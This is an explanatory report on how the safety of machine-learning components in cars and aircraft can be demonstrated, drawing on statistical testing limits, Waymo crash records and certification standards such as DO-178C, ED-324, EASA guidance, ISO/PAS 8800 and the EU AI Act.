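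The trials also have to be independent, which video frames of the same sign are not, because errors on that sign tend to repeat. If a camera takes 30 images a second and films each sign for three seconds, 30,000 images show only about 330 signs. The developers then have closer to 330 independent trials than 30,000, which would put an upper limit of about 0.9 per cent on the error rate.

Whole journeys can be related too, because the same storm or awkward junction can cause mistakes on several of them. Salako and Zhao (2022) extended the conservative method to assessors who doubt that their tests are independent, in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. They found that assuming independence is sometimes harmless and sometimes far too optimistic. In some of their scenarios, a record with no failures gives less confidence than a record with a few, because a long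 run without failures may mean only that the tests were much alike.

Because retraining can change any of a model's answers, it raises the question of whether the old results still count. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much extra driving a new version would need if the old one had completed 69 million miles without a death:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
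|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80 per cent confidence, the new version needs more miles than the old one did. The assessors had strong reason to think the old version was 100 times safer than people, but they believe less strongly that the new one is no worse.

The same question arises when a system's surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven safely in a city through a winter and will now drive there in summer. In the paper's example, even with 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones.

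### Errors that nobody counts

A crash of the software leaves a record, but a silent error may leave none. If people notice only a share *d* of a component's errors, a run of *n* uses with no reported error limits the error rate to

*p* ≈ 3 / (*n* × *d*)

If drivers report one in 50 misread signs, then 30,000 readings without a complaint show only that the error rate is below 0.5 per cent. The same applies when one language model marks another's answers. If the marker misses half of the errors, perhaps because it makes the same ones, the upper limit on the error rate doubles.

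Developers can avoid this by checking a random sample of outputs against the truth. The sample must include outputs that looked fine. If a company reviews only the readings that its software rejected or that customers complained about, it will learn nothing about errors that the model made with high confidence and that nobody noticed.

Finding out whether software made the right decision can take some work. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) explains why for a monitor that can override a car's driving software. If the monitor lets the car continue, later recordings show whether it should have intervened. If it brakes, the recordings can't show what would have happened otherwise, so analysts have to simulate that, and the answer depends on the simulation.

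Salako and Muhammad also found that a log has to record what kind of error occurred. Under one plausible set of prior beliefs, an assessor who learns that the monitor missed a danger loses all confidence in the monitor, and no amount of clean driving restores it. An assessor with the same beliefs whose log records only "one failure" can regain confidence as clean driving accumulates. Both reason as cautiously as their data allow, so the second assessor ends up more optimistic only because the log contains less information.

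### From a system target to a requirement on a model

Many functions have far less strict targets than 10⁻⁹, because something else can prevent an accident when they fail. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows how engineers could turn such a target into a requirement on a neural network. Its example is an emergency braking system for aircraft on the ground. A camera films the taxiway ahead, and the network detects No Entry signs so that the system can warn the crew. The system can also brake by itself, but the analysis covers only the warning.

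1. The pilots should see the sign anyway, so a failed warning counts as a minor failure. Aviation guidance allows a minor failure up to once in 1,000 flight hours.
2. A *fault tree* works backwards from the failed warning to its possible causes. The cockpit display may malfunction, other hardware may break, or the braking controller may malfunction, for instance because the network's part of the system did not confirm a sign.
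3. Each cause gets a share of the permitted failures. The network's share is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, which the analysis halves on the assumption that an average flight lasts four hours and passes two such signs. That leaves 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one missed sign in 5,000 taxi operations.
4. The network has time to examine 12 images before the aircraft is too close to stop. The system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six, so it misses the sign if seven or more images fail.

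If the network misses a sign in each image with probability *q*, independently of the other images, the chance of missing it altogether is

P(missed) = Σ (from *i* = 7 to 12) C(12, *i*) *q*ⁱ (1 − *q*)¹²⁻ⁱ

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The result equals the target when *q* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives about one missed sign in 20,000. A network that misses a sign in one image out of ten is well within reach of current methods.

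Because the requirement permits errors, developers have to estimate the network's error rate instead of hoping for a test with no errors. Pai calculates that they need at least 26,393 independent images to have a 99.9 per cent chance of measuring the rate to within 1.2 percentage points. His formula is cautious, and others would require fewer images.

Giving the network a failure probability in the fault tree is unusual, since aviation engineers normally assign them only to hardware and rely on careful development to control software errors. It seems justified here because the inputs that trigger the network's errors, like those that trigger software bugs, arrive unpredictably.

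The independence assumption is a bigger problem. Suppose one sign in 1,000 is so dirty or badly lit that the network misses it in all 12 images. The network could still meet the requirement of one miss in ten images, but it would miss at least one sign in 1,000, five times the target. Under the formula, even a network that misses 2 per cent of images could meet a target of 10⁻⁹ per sign, which is hard to believe because fog on an airfield can obscure a sign in every image.

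Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent. He argues that engineers may assume independence when they set the requirements, but not when they check whether the system meets them. That check therefore means testing the whole warning function on real sequences of images. By the rule of three, showing a miss rate below 2 × 10⁻⁴ would take 15,000 separate approaches to a sign without a miss. The method also leaves out false alarms, which Pai plans to add.

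### What a fleet's record can show

Companies with vehicles already on the road can use their accident records as evidence, and Waymo has the largest record. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

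Those figures imply about 64 Waymo crashes. With so few, the 95 per cent interval, allowing only for chance, is about 60 to 76 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers. The reduction also varied by city, from 76 per cent in Phoenix and 71 per cent in Los Angeles to only 35 per cent in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). The overall figure therefore depends on where the cars drove most and is a poor guide to cities where they have not yet driven.

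*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises another comparison, based on published crash rates for human drivers, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes one based on insurance claims. Waymo's own latest figures appear in Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) and Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026).

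| Comparison | Miles without a human driver | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Published crash rates (2024) | 7.1 million | 55% fewer police-reported crashes, 80% fewer with a reported injury |
| Insurance claims, all drivers | 25.3 million | 88% fewer for property damage, 92% fewer for injury |
| Insurance claims, newer cars only | 25.3 million | 86% fewer for property damage, 90% fewer for injury |
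| IIHS (July 2026) | About 50 million | 68% fewer crashes |
| Waymo (September 2026) | 271 million | 82% fewer crashes with an injury |

The comparison with newer cars shows that Waymo's advantage doesn't come simply from driving modern vehicles with good brakes. Waymo's September figure amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies that Waymo had about 185. With that many, chance would move the 82 per cent by only two or three points either way. The remaining doubt is mostly about the comparison with human drivers, such as whether they used similar roads and how many of their minor crashes went unrecorded. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, adds that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

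Together, these studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer ordinary crashes than people do, but much weaker evidence about deaths. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in none, that would be slightly too few miles to show, by the rule of three, that they are no deadlier than people. Showing that driverless cars cause 20 per cent fewer deaths would take about five billion miles, according to a RAND Corporation study that Zhao and colleagues use for comparison.

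That calculation also overstates the evidence, because it assumes the car stayed the same for all 271 million miles, when Waymo has updated its software and entered new cities during that time. The US death rate includes rural roads and motorways, so it is only a rough comparison for taxis that have mostly worked in cities.

Crash records also don't count silent errors. If a car misreads a 30 sign as 80 and speeds down an empty street without crashing, that mile is recorded as safe. The records don't measure the model by itself either, since the car's safeguards and remote staff prevent some of the crashes that its errors would have caused.

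### Overall harm or each hazard?

A regulator could accept a system because it does less harm overall than whatever it replaces. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of robotic surgery. Human surgeons make mistakes fairly often, so even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk, and it might operate where a surgeon could not. The same argument can be made for self-driving cars. If Waymo's figures are right, keeping its cars off the road until engineers had controlled every hazard would have meant 841 more crashes with injuries.

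Safety standards generally take the other approach and assess each hazard separately. Under ISO 26262, as Salako and Muhammad summarise it, engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe it would be, how often the situation arises and how easily somebody could control it. The rating determines how rigorously they must develop the function involved. A good result on one hazard doesn't make up for a bad result on another.

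Suppose human drivers drag a pedestrian after a crash once in 100 million miles, and a driverless fleet does so five times. At the IIHS rates, the fleet would still have 128 crashes over that distance against 406 for human drivers, so the extra dragging cases would barely show in the total. The pedestrians harmed this way are not the people the fleet saves, and they never agreed to the exchange. After the Cruise car dragged a woman in San Francisco, the company could change the software, and a better average would have been a poor excuse for not doing so.

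Thousands of cars with the same software can also make the same mistake on the same day, whereas human drivers make their mistakes separately. Waymo's cars all met the dark traffic lights in San Francisco at once, and the result was congestion. A shared fault in the braking software could outweigh years of good safety figures, and those figures would not have shown the risk.

The choice of evidence should depend on how common the harm is. For minor crashes, 271 million miles of driving are better evidence than an engineer's list of hazards. For deaths and fleet-wide failures, the evidence from driving arrives too late, so regulators have to rely on hazard analysis, guards and tests of specific dangers.

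Operators can limit the harm from misjudging safety by expanding slowly. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes *confidence bootstrapping*, in which each period of safe driving supports a claim about only a limited period ahead. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a fleet that has driven ten million miles without a severe crash a 91 per cent chance of driving the next million without one, which may be enough to justify driving that million but not the next billion.

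The first people to share the road with the fleet still take an unmeasured risk. In their 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini accept that some systems may have to start with less demanding targets. They argue that setting such targets should be an open political decision about acceptable risk, and that engineers should not stretch the evidence to make the decision look technical.

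## What do certification rules ask of AI components?

Once somebody has decided how much risk is acceptable, regulators need evidence that a product meets that target. Testing can't provide it for the strictest targets, so for decades regulators have also relied on how carefully a company develops its software. They require more care where a failure could do more harm.

Machine learning undermines several steps developers use to demonstrate that care. Regulators and standards bodies are writing replacements, many of which are still drafts. Some require only that developers build a model carefully, while others also require a way to catch its wrong answers in use.

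### From hazards to integrity levels

Certification starts with a hazard analysis. Engineers list the ways a function could fail, judge how bad each failure would be, and give the function an integrity level. Industrial plants use the four safety integrity levels (SILs) of IEC 61508. Aviation uses development assurance levels (DALs), and developers of aircraft software follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard that both US and European regulators accept.

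| Worst result of a failure | Permitted frequency per flight hour | DAL | Objectives in DO-178C | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 | Every decision |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 | Every statement |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | D | 26 | No rule |
| No safety effect | No limit | E | 0 | No rule |

An *objective* is something the developer must show, for instance that the requirements are consistent with one another. The frequencies apply to the aircraft's function as a whole, not to its software. The work increases most from level D to level C.

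The car industry's ISO 26262 standard defines four *automotive safety integrity levels* (ASILs), from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and controllability (1 to 3, where 3 is the hardest to control). A common shortcut for finding the level is to add the three numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, and a lower total needs only ordinary quality management.

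Suppose a car reads a 30 sign as 80 and accelerates in a town. A crash could kill somebody, so severity scores 3, and cars often drive in towns, so exposure scores 4. If at least 90 per cent of drivers could avoid harm, the standard's guidance scores controllability at 2, which brings the total to 9, and the function needs ASIL C. But drivers in one simulator experiment took over in only about 85 per cent of silent failures. At that rate controllability would score 3 and the function would need ASIL D, so a failure that gives no warning can raise the level of care a function needs.

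### Which checks still work on a trained network?

DO-178C starts from written requirements, such as "brake if the gap is below 50 metres". Programmers turn each requirement into a detailed design and then into code, and record the links between them. This *traceability* exposes requirements that have no code, and code that has no requirement and may do something nobody asked for. Reviewers read the requirements, design and code, and testers derive their tests from the requirements.

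*Structural coverage* measures how much of the program those tests have exercised. Suppose a program brakes if there is an obstacle ahead and either the gap is below 50 metres or the driver is already braking. At level C, the tests have to run every statement, so one test in which the car brakes is enough for this rule. Level B also needs a test in which it doesn't brake. At level A, the tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself, which takes four tests:

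| Obstacle ahead | Gap below 50 metres | Driver braking | Does the car brake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows differ only in the obstacle, the first and third only in the gap, and the last two only in the driver. If the tests don't run some of the code, either the tests are incomplete or that code has no documented purpose.

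Test coverage reveals almost nothing about a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of the network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage. The code that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds, and it performs the same steps on a pizza advertisement as on a road sign.

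Developers also can't trace a requirement about snowy signs to the parameters, because no parameter corresponds to it. DO-178C requires developers to verify each value in data that control a program, such as a table of engine limits. An engineer can do this for an engine limit by looking up the right value, but nobody can say whether one of a network's parameters should be 0.031 or 0.032.

Other steps still make sense for a neural network. Engineers can analyse hazards, test the network against its requirements, and record exactly which version is on the aircraft. They can also apply DO-178C in full to the ordinary code that runs the network.

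Developers lose much less at level D, where DO-178C doesn't require structural coverage or a review of the source code, so minor functions are a natural place for regulators to start.

### The draft aviation standard

Since 2019, a joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, has been working on a standard for machine learning in aviation. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983. It covers aircraft and air traffic management, and adds a layer between the existing standards for whole systems and those for software and hardware.

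SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA that August, describes the standard's seventh draft. Developers could use the draft only for models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and only if the hazard analysis put the component at DAL C or below. The committee planned to cover *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and error, in a second edition.

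The committee was working through about 1,800 comments from an SAE ballot and hoped to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's annual report that month still listed it as under development (EUROCAE, 2026), and it had not appeared by early December. The working group's page, *WG-114*, lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with worked examples and other supporting material to follow in mid-2027.

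The draft mainly covers development. SAE International and EUROCAE describe its approach as "performance-based" and equate safety in machine learning with performance at agreed thresholds. They also treat a deployed model as ordinary software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A model that meets a target of 97 per cent accuracy would presumably count as correct even when it gives a wrong answer. Any monitor or backup to catch wrong answers would have to come from the safety assessment of the wider system, which the draft leaves largely unchanged.

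### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA has published its expectations in a series of concept papers. They aren't law, but a company seeking approval for a system can learn from them what evidence EASA is likely to want. The main idea is *learning assurance*, which means planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process, so that the model meets its requirements and works on new inputs.

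EASA set out the method in Issue 2 of the concept paper in March 2024. A company might apply this method to the camera that finds No Entry signs on taxiways.

1. *Define the conditions.* The company lists the circumstances in which the network must work, with a range for each, such as brightness, rain and blur from vibration. This list is the *operational design domain*. Some ranges depend on others, so the network might have to cope with rain by day but not at night.
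2. *Set requirements for the data.* These cover where the images come from, how accurate the labels must be, and how well the images represent the listed conditions.
3. *Prepare the data.* The company collects, labels and cleans the images, then splits them into separate sets for training, validation and testing.
4. *Plan the learning.* It chooses a type of model and a measure of error, and estimates how much worse the network could do on new images than on its training images.
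5. *Train and compare.* It trains candidate networks and uses the validation images to choose among them.
6. *Verify the result.* It measures the chosen network's errors on the test images. It also tries noisy images, bad weather, unfamiliar objects and images designed to fool the network. If the company then changes the network because of the results, it may need a new set of test images.
7. *Convert the network.* The company freezes the parameters, adapts the network to the aircraft's computer, and shows that the conversion hasn't harmed its behaviour.
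8. *Verify it again.* It repeats the tests on the converted network and passes the measured error rate to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system.

The estimate in step 4 is the weakest part. EASA gives an example of a mathematical limit on the gap between a model's average error on its training data and its average error on new data:

gap < √( ( *d* × ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/δ) ) / *N* )

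Here *N* is the number of training images, δ is the chance that the limit fails, and *d* is the *VC dimension*, which measures how many different patterns that type of model could fit. If *d* is 10,000, which is small for a neural network, and δ is 5 per cent, the gap could be as large as 23 percentage points with a million images. A network with a 2 per cent error rate on its training images might then have a 25 per cent error rate on new ones. Reducing the limit to about 1 point would take roughly a billion images.

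EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for large models unless developers have an unreasonable amount of training data. Developers can instead calculate a tighter limit from the test results, but they need a large test set to do so. EASA also notes that these errors are averages, so a model can have a low average error and still perform badly in fog.

EASA leaves the choice of tools to the developer. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) says that how to meet many of the objectives is therefore an open question, and proposes its own set of processes.

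### What EASA asks for in flight

Learning assurance reduces the number of wrong answers but doesn't catch any. EASA therefore adds objectives for the system in use, and several are aimed directly at silent failure:

- The system should check that its inputs are within the operational design domain.
- It should estimate its confidence in each output, and check that the outputs and the confidence stay within set limits.
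- It should tell the user when something has failed, and what the failure affects.
- It should record enough data for investigators to reconstruct what it did.

These are the rejection methods and monitors described in earlier sections, and they have the same weaknesses. EASA accepts that checking whether an input is inside the domain is much harder for images than for a few numbers. A dirty No Entry sign on a clear day is inside the domain, and if the network overlooks it with high confidence, all of these checks may miss the error.

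A conventional backup could limit the harm. EASA suggests monitoring the AI's output and, when it looks wrong, switching the AI off and handing over to a traditional system. But it presents this as a remedy when developers can't fully meet the objectives for learning assurance and explanation. A network that met them all would still make some errors. The separate safety assessment can require a backup for such a network, but whether it does depends on how thorough the assessment is.

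Aviation engineers can normally develop two independent components to a lower assurance level than one component doing the same job alone. For now, EASA doesn't allow such reductions inside a machine-learning component, and developers who duplicate a function should check that the errors of the two copies are uncorrelated.

Issue 2 also limits where developers may use machine learning. EASA will initially accept learning from labelled examples only up to DAL C, and learning from unlabelled data only at DAL D. For air traffic software, Issue 2 is slightly stricter than the draft ED-324, which allows one more level of criticality on both scales used for such software.

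### From guidance to European rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA proposed its first regulations on AI in NPA 2025-07. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them under their supervision. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying it would limit how critical an AI system can be and ban systems from learning in operation. Companies would have to define measurable performance indicators and detect deviations in service.

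That kind of monitoring can show that a network has started to miss more signs. It usually can't prevent the first miss, and it works only if somebody finds out which answers were wrong.

In the same article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, warns that AI at the limits of its intended conditions might stop answering or might make up a solution without telling the crew. Pilots can plan for the first failure, but the second is silent. The association wants people to remain the sole decision-makers, but a made-up answer can still mislead them.

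The rules will not be final for some time. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation.

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, systems that reason from stored knowledge, and *advanced automation*, in which the human user may be remote or absent. A system depends much more on monitors and backups when nobody is there to notice its errors.

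*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the paper's opening chapters, describes two further changes. Developers could use ready-made language models, but only in low-criticality functions and after careful evaluation. EASA also proposes to credit a *net safety benefit*, so that if an AI system clearly makes flying safer overall, its developers could work to an assurance level one step lower, except where a failure could be catastrophic.

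This would be a notable change from assessing each hazard separately. It could bring useful warning systems into service sooner, but with less evidence about their errors.

### The American approach

The FAA has started with individual products. Its first example is a function from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe how a small neural network replaced an algorithm that needed far more computing power. Collins gave the FAA details of the network, its training data and its test results, and the two agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules.

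The case was favourable because the function is at DAL D, the pilot makes the decision, and Collins could presumably use the older algorithm to calculate the right answer for any test. A network that looks for signs in camera images has no such algorithm to check it against.

Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that the FAA is concerned about ED-324, because the draft emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished model. The FAA wants developers to set requirements for six characteristics of the deployed model and show that it meets them:

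- how closely its outputs match the expected ones
- how it behaves inside and outside its operational design domain
- its expected error
- how much confidence its outputs deserve
- how much its output changes when the input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

This list is more informative about silent failure than a record of development steps, because it covers how often the model is wrong and how it behaves on unfamiliar inputs. But the characteristics describe the model in general and don't by themselves block a particular wrong answer.

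### Industrial plants and cars

IEC 61508 predates the current wave of machine learning. Its 2010 edition mentions AI as a way to correct faults and recommends against it for SIL 2 and above. In 2024, ISO and its sister body IEC published a technical report, *ISO/IEC TR 5469*, on how AI and functional safety fit together. It sorts uses of AI by their effect on safety:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
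|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety function, and can make its decisions | A network that decides when to stop a robot |
| A2 | Part of a safety function, but can't make its decisions | A model that looks for wear in the robot's brakes |
| B1 | Helps to develop a safety function that can make automated decisions using AI | A model that generates training images for the robot's network |
| B2 | Helps to develop a safety function without such decisions | A model that suggests tests for an ordinary program |
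| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it | A planner whose mistakes make the emergency stop act more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model that forecasts orders on a separate computer |

The report also divides the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology under existing safety standards. For Class II, those standards leave gaps, but engineers can identify further methods to fill them. For Class III, no known methods fill them. A small decision tree that engineers can read in full might belong to Class I. A deep network belongs to Class II at best.

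TR 5469 addresses silent failure directly. It discusses using several different models, switching to a backup, and supervising an AI component with a simpler function that keeps it within safe limits. As a technical report, it offers advice but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC are developing a stricter successor, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The examples part was still at committee stage in April 2026.

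*ISO/PAS 8800*, published in December 2024, covers AI in cars. It supplements ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers performance limits. *ISO/PAS 8800* addresses the causes of weaknesses in AI components. For example, a component may misread snow-covered signs because its training set had none. Under the standard, developers derive safety requirements for the AI, manage their data to meet them, and write an argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

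Most of that work takes place before the car is sold, but ISO/PAS 8800 also covers monitoring after release and design measures that limit the effect of AI errors. The developer decides which of these each function needs. A car maker could choose a strong monitor for the braking system and none for the sign classifier, as long as its argument justified the difference.

### The EU AI Act and medical devices

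The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets legal duties for *high-risk* systems, which include AI that serves as a safety component in many regulated products. Article 15 requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It allows but does not require developers to achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, so a developer can comply without a fail-safe plan if it achieves robustness in another way.

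Other articles relevant to silent failure require developers to state how accurate a system is and design it to keep logs. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to interpret and override its output and, where appropriate, stop the system in a safe state. They must also be aware of automation bias. A stop button helps only after somebody has noticed a failure, and the evidence suggests that human reviewers often miss failures.

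These duties don't yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists itself, such as the control of critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The Act doesn't impose these duties directly on aircraft and cars, but the EU must take the duties into account when it writes aviation and vehicle rules. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response for aviation.

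Medical rules also emphasise the development process and control of changes. The international standard IEC 62304 sorts medical software into classes A, B and C according to the injury it could contribute to, and requires more development tasks for the higher classes. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration lets the maker of an AI device submit a plan for future changes, including how it will test each one. The maker can then update the model within that plan without a new application. The plan helps prevent an update from making the device worse unnoticed. But a radiology program that misses a tumour without warning may still be within its approved error rate, and the radiologist usually has to catch the error.

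The rules that deal most directly with wrong answers in use are mostly advice or proposals:

| Rules | Force in December 2026 | Measures against wrong answers in use |
|---|---|---|
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft standard | Left mainly to the wider system's safety assessment |
| EASA's concept paper | Guidance | Checks on inputs, outputs and confidence, alerts, and in some cases a backup |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed regulation | Monitoring for deviations in service |
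| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published advice | Supervision, backups and diverse models, as options |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | Design measures and monitoring, chosen by the developer |
| EU AI Act | Law, with high-risk duties postponed | Resilience, logs and human control, with fail-safe plans optional |

### Does careful development make a model safe?

The FAA's concern about ED-324 is a new version of an old criticism. Records of a company's development process don't directly show how the product behaves, which is what passengers depend on. In *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a US National Research Council committee argued that a rigorous process isn't in itself evidence of dependability. The committee wanted developers to state what their software must do to be safe and to give direct evidence that it does so.

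The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show that software can meet its requirements and still be unsafe. In 2018 and 2019, two of these aircraft crashed and 346 people died after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing's hazard analysis had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. More code reviews would not have corrected that assumption. Limiting machine learning to DAL C depends on the same kind of judgement, because the limit would still allow machine learning in a component that engineers had wrongly rated as "major".

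Defenders of process rules can point out that coding errors in certified software have very rarely caused an airliner to crash, even though nobody could have tested that software for a billion hours. It is hard to tell how much DO-178C contributed to this record, because the same aircraft also have redundant computers, trained crews and cautious manufacturers.

How far test results can be trusted also depends on the process behind them. Suppose a network reads 30,000 test signs correctly, but half of those images were also in its training set. The score is then poor evidence about new signs, and an inspector could discover the overlap only from records of where the images came from. EASA's rules on separate data sets are process rules, but without them the direct evidence that critics want would be much weaker.

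The record is weaker support for learned components, since the software behind it went through traceability and coverage checks that don't work on a network's parameters. That is a good reason for regulators to stop at DAL C for now. Another is that the failure rates required at higher levels take too long to demonstrate in service. An aircraft may have a major failure up to once in 100,000 flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes 300,000 hours without such a failure, which 100 airliners flying 3,000 hours a year could complete in one year. At the catastrophic level, the same fleet would need 10,000 years. Up to DAL C, regulators can therefore compare a developer's paperwork with what the component does in service, provided that somebody checks enough of its outputs to find the silent errors.
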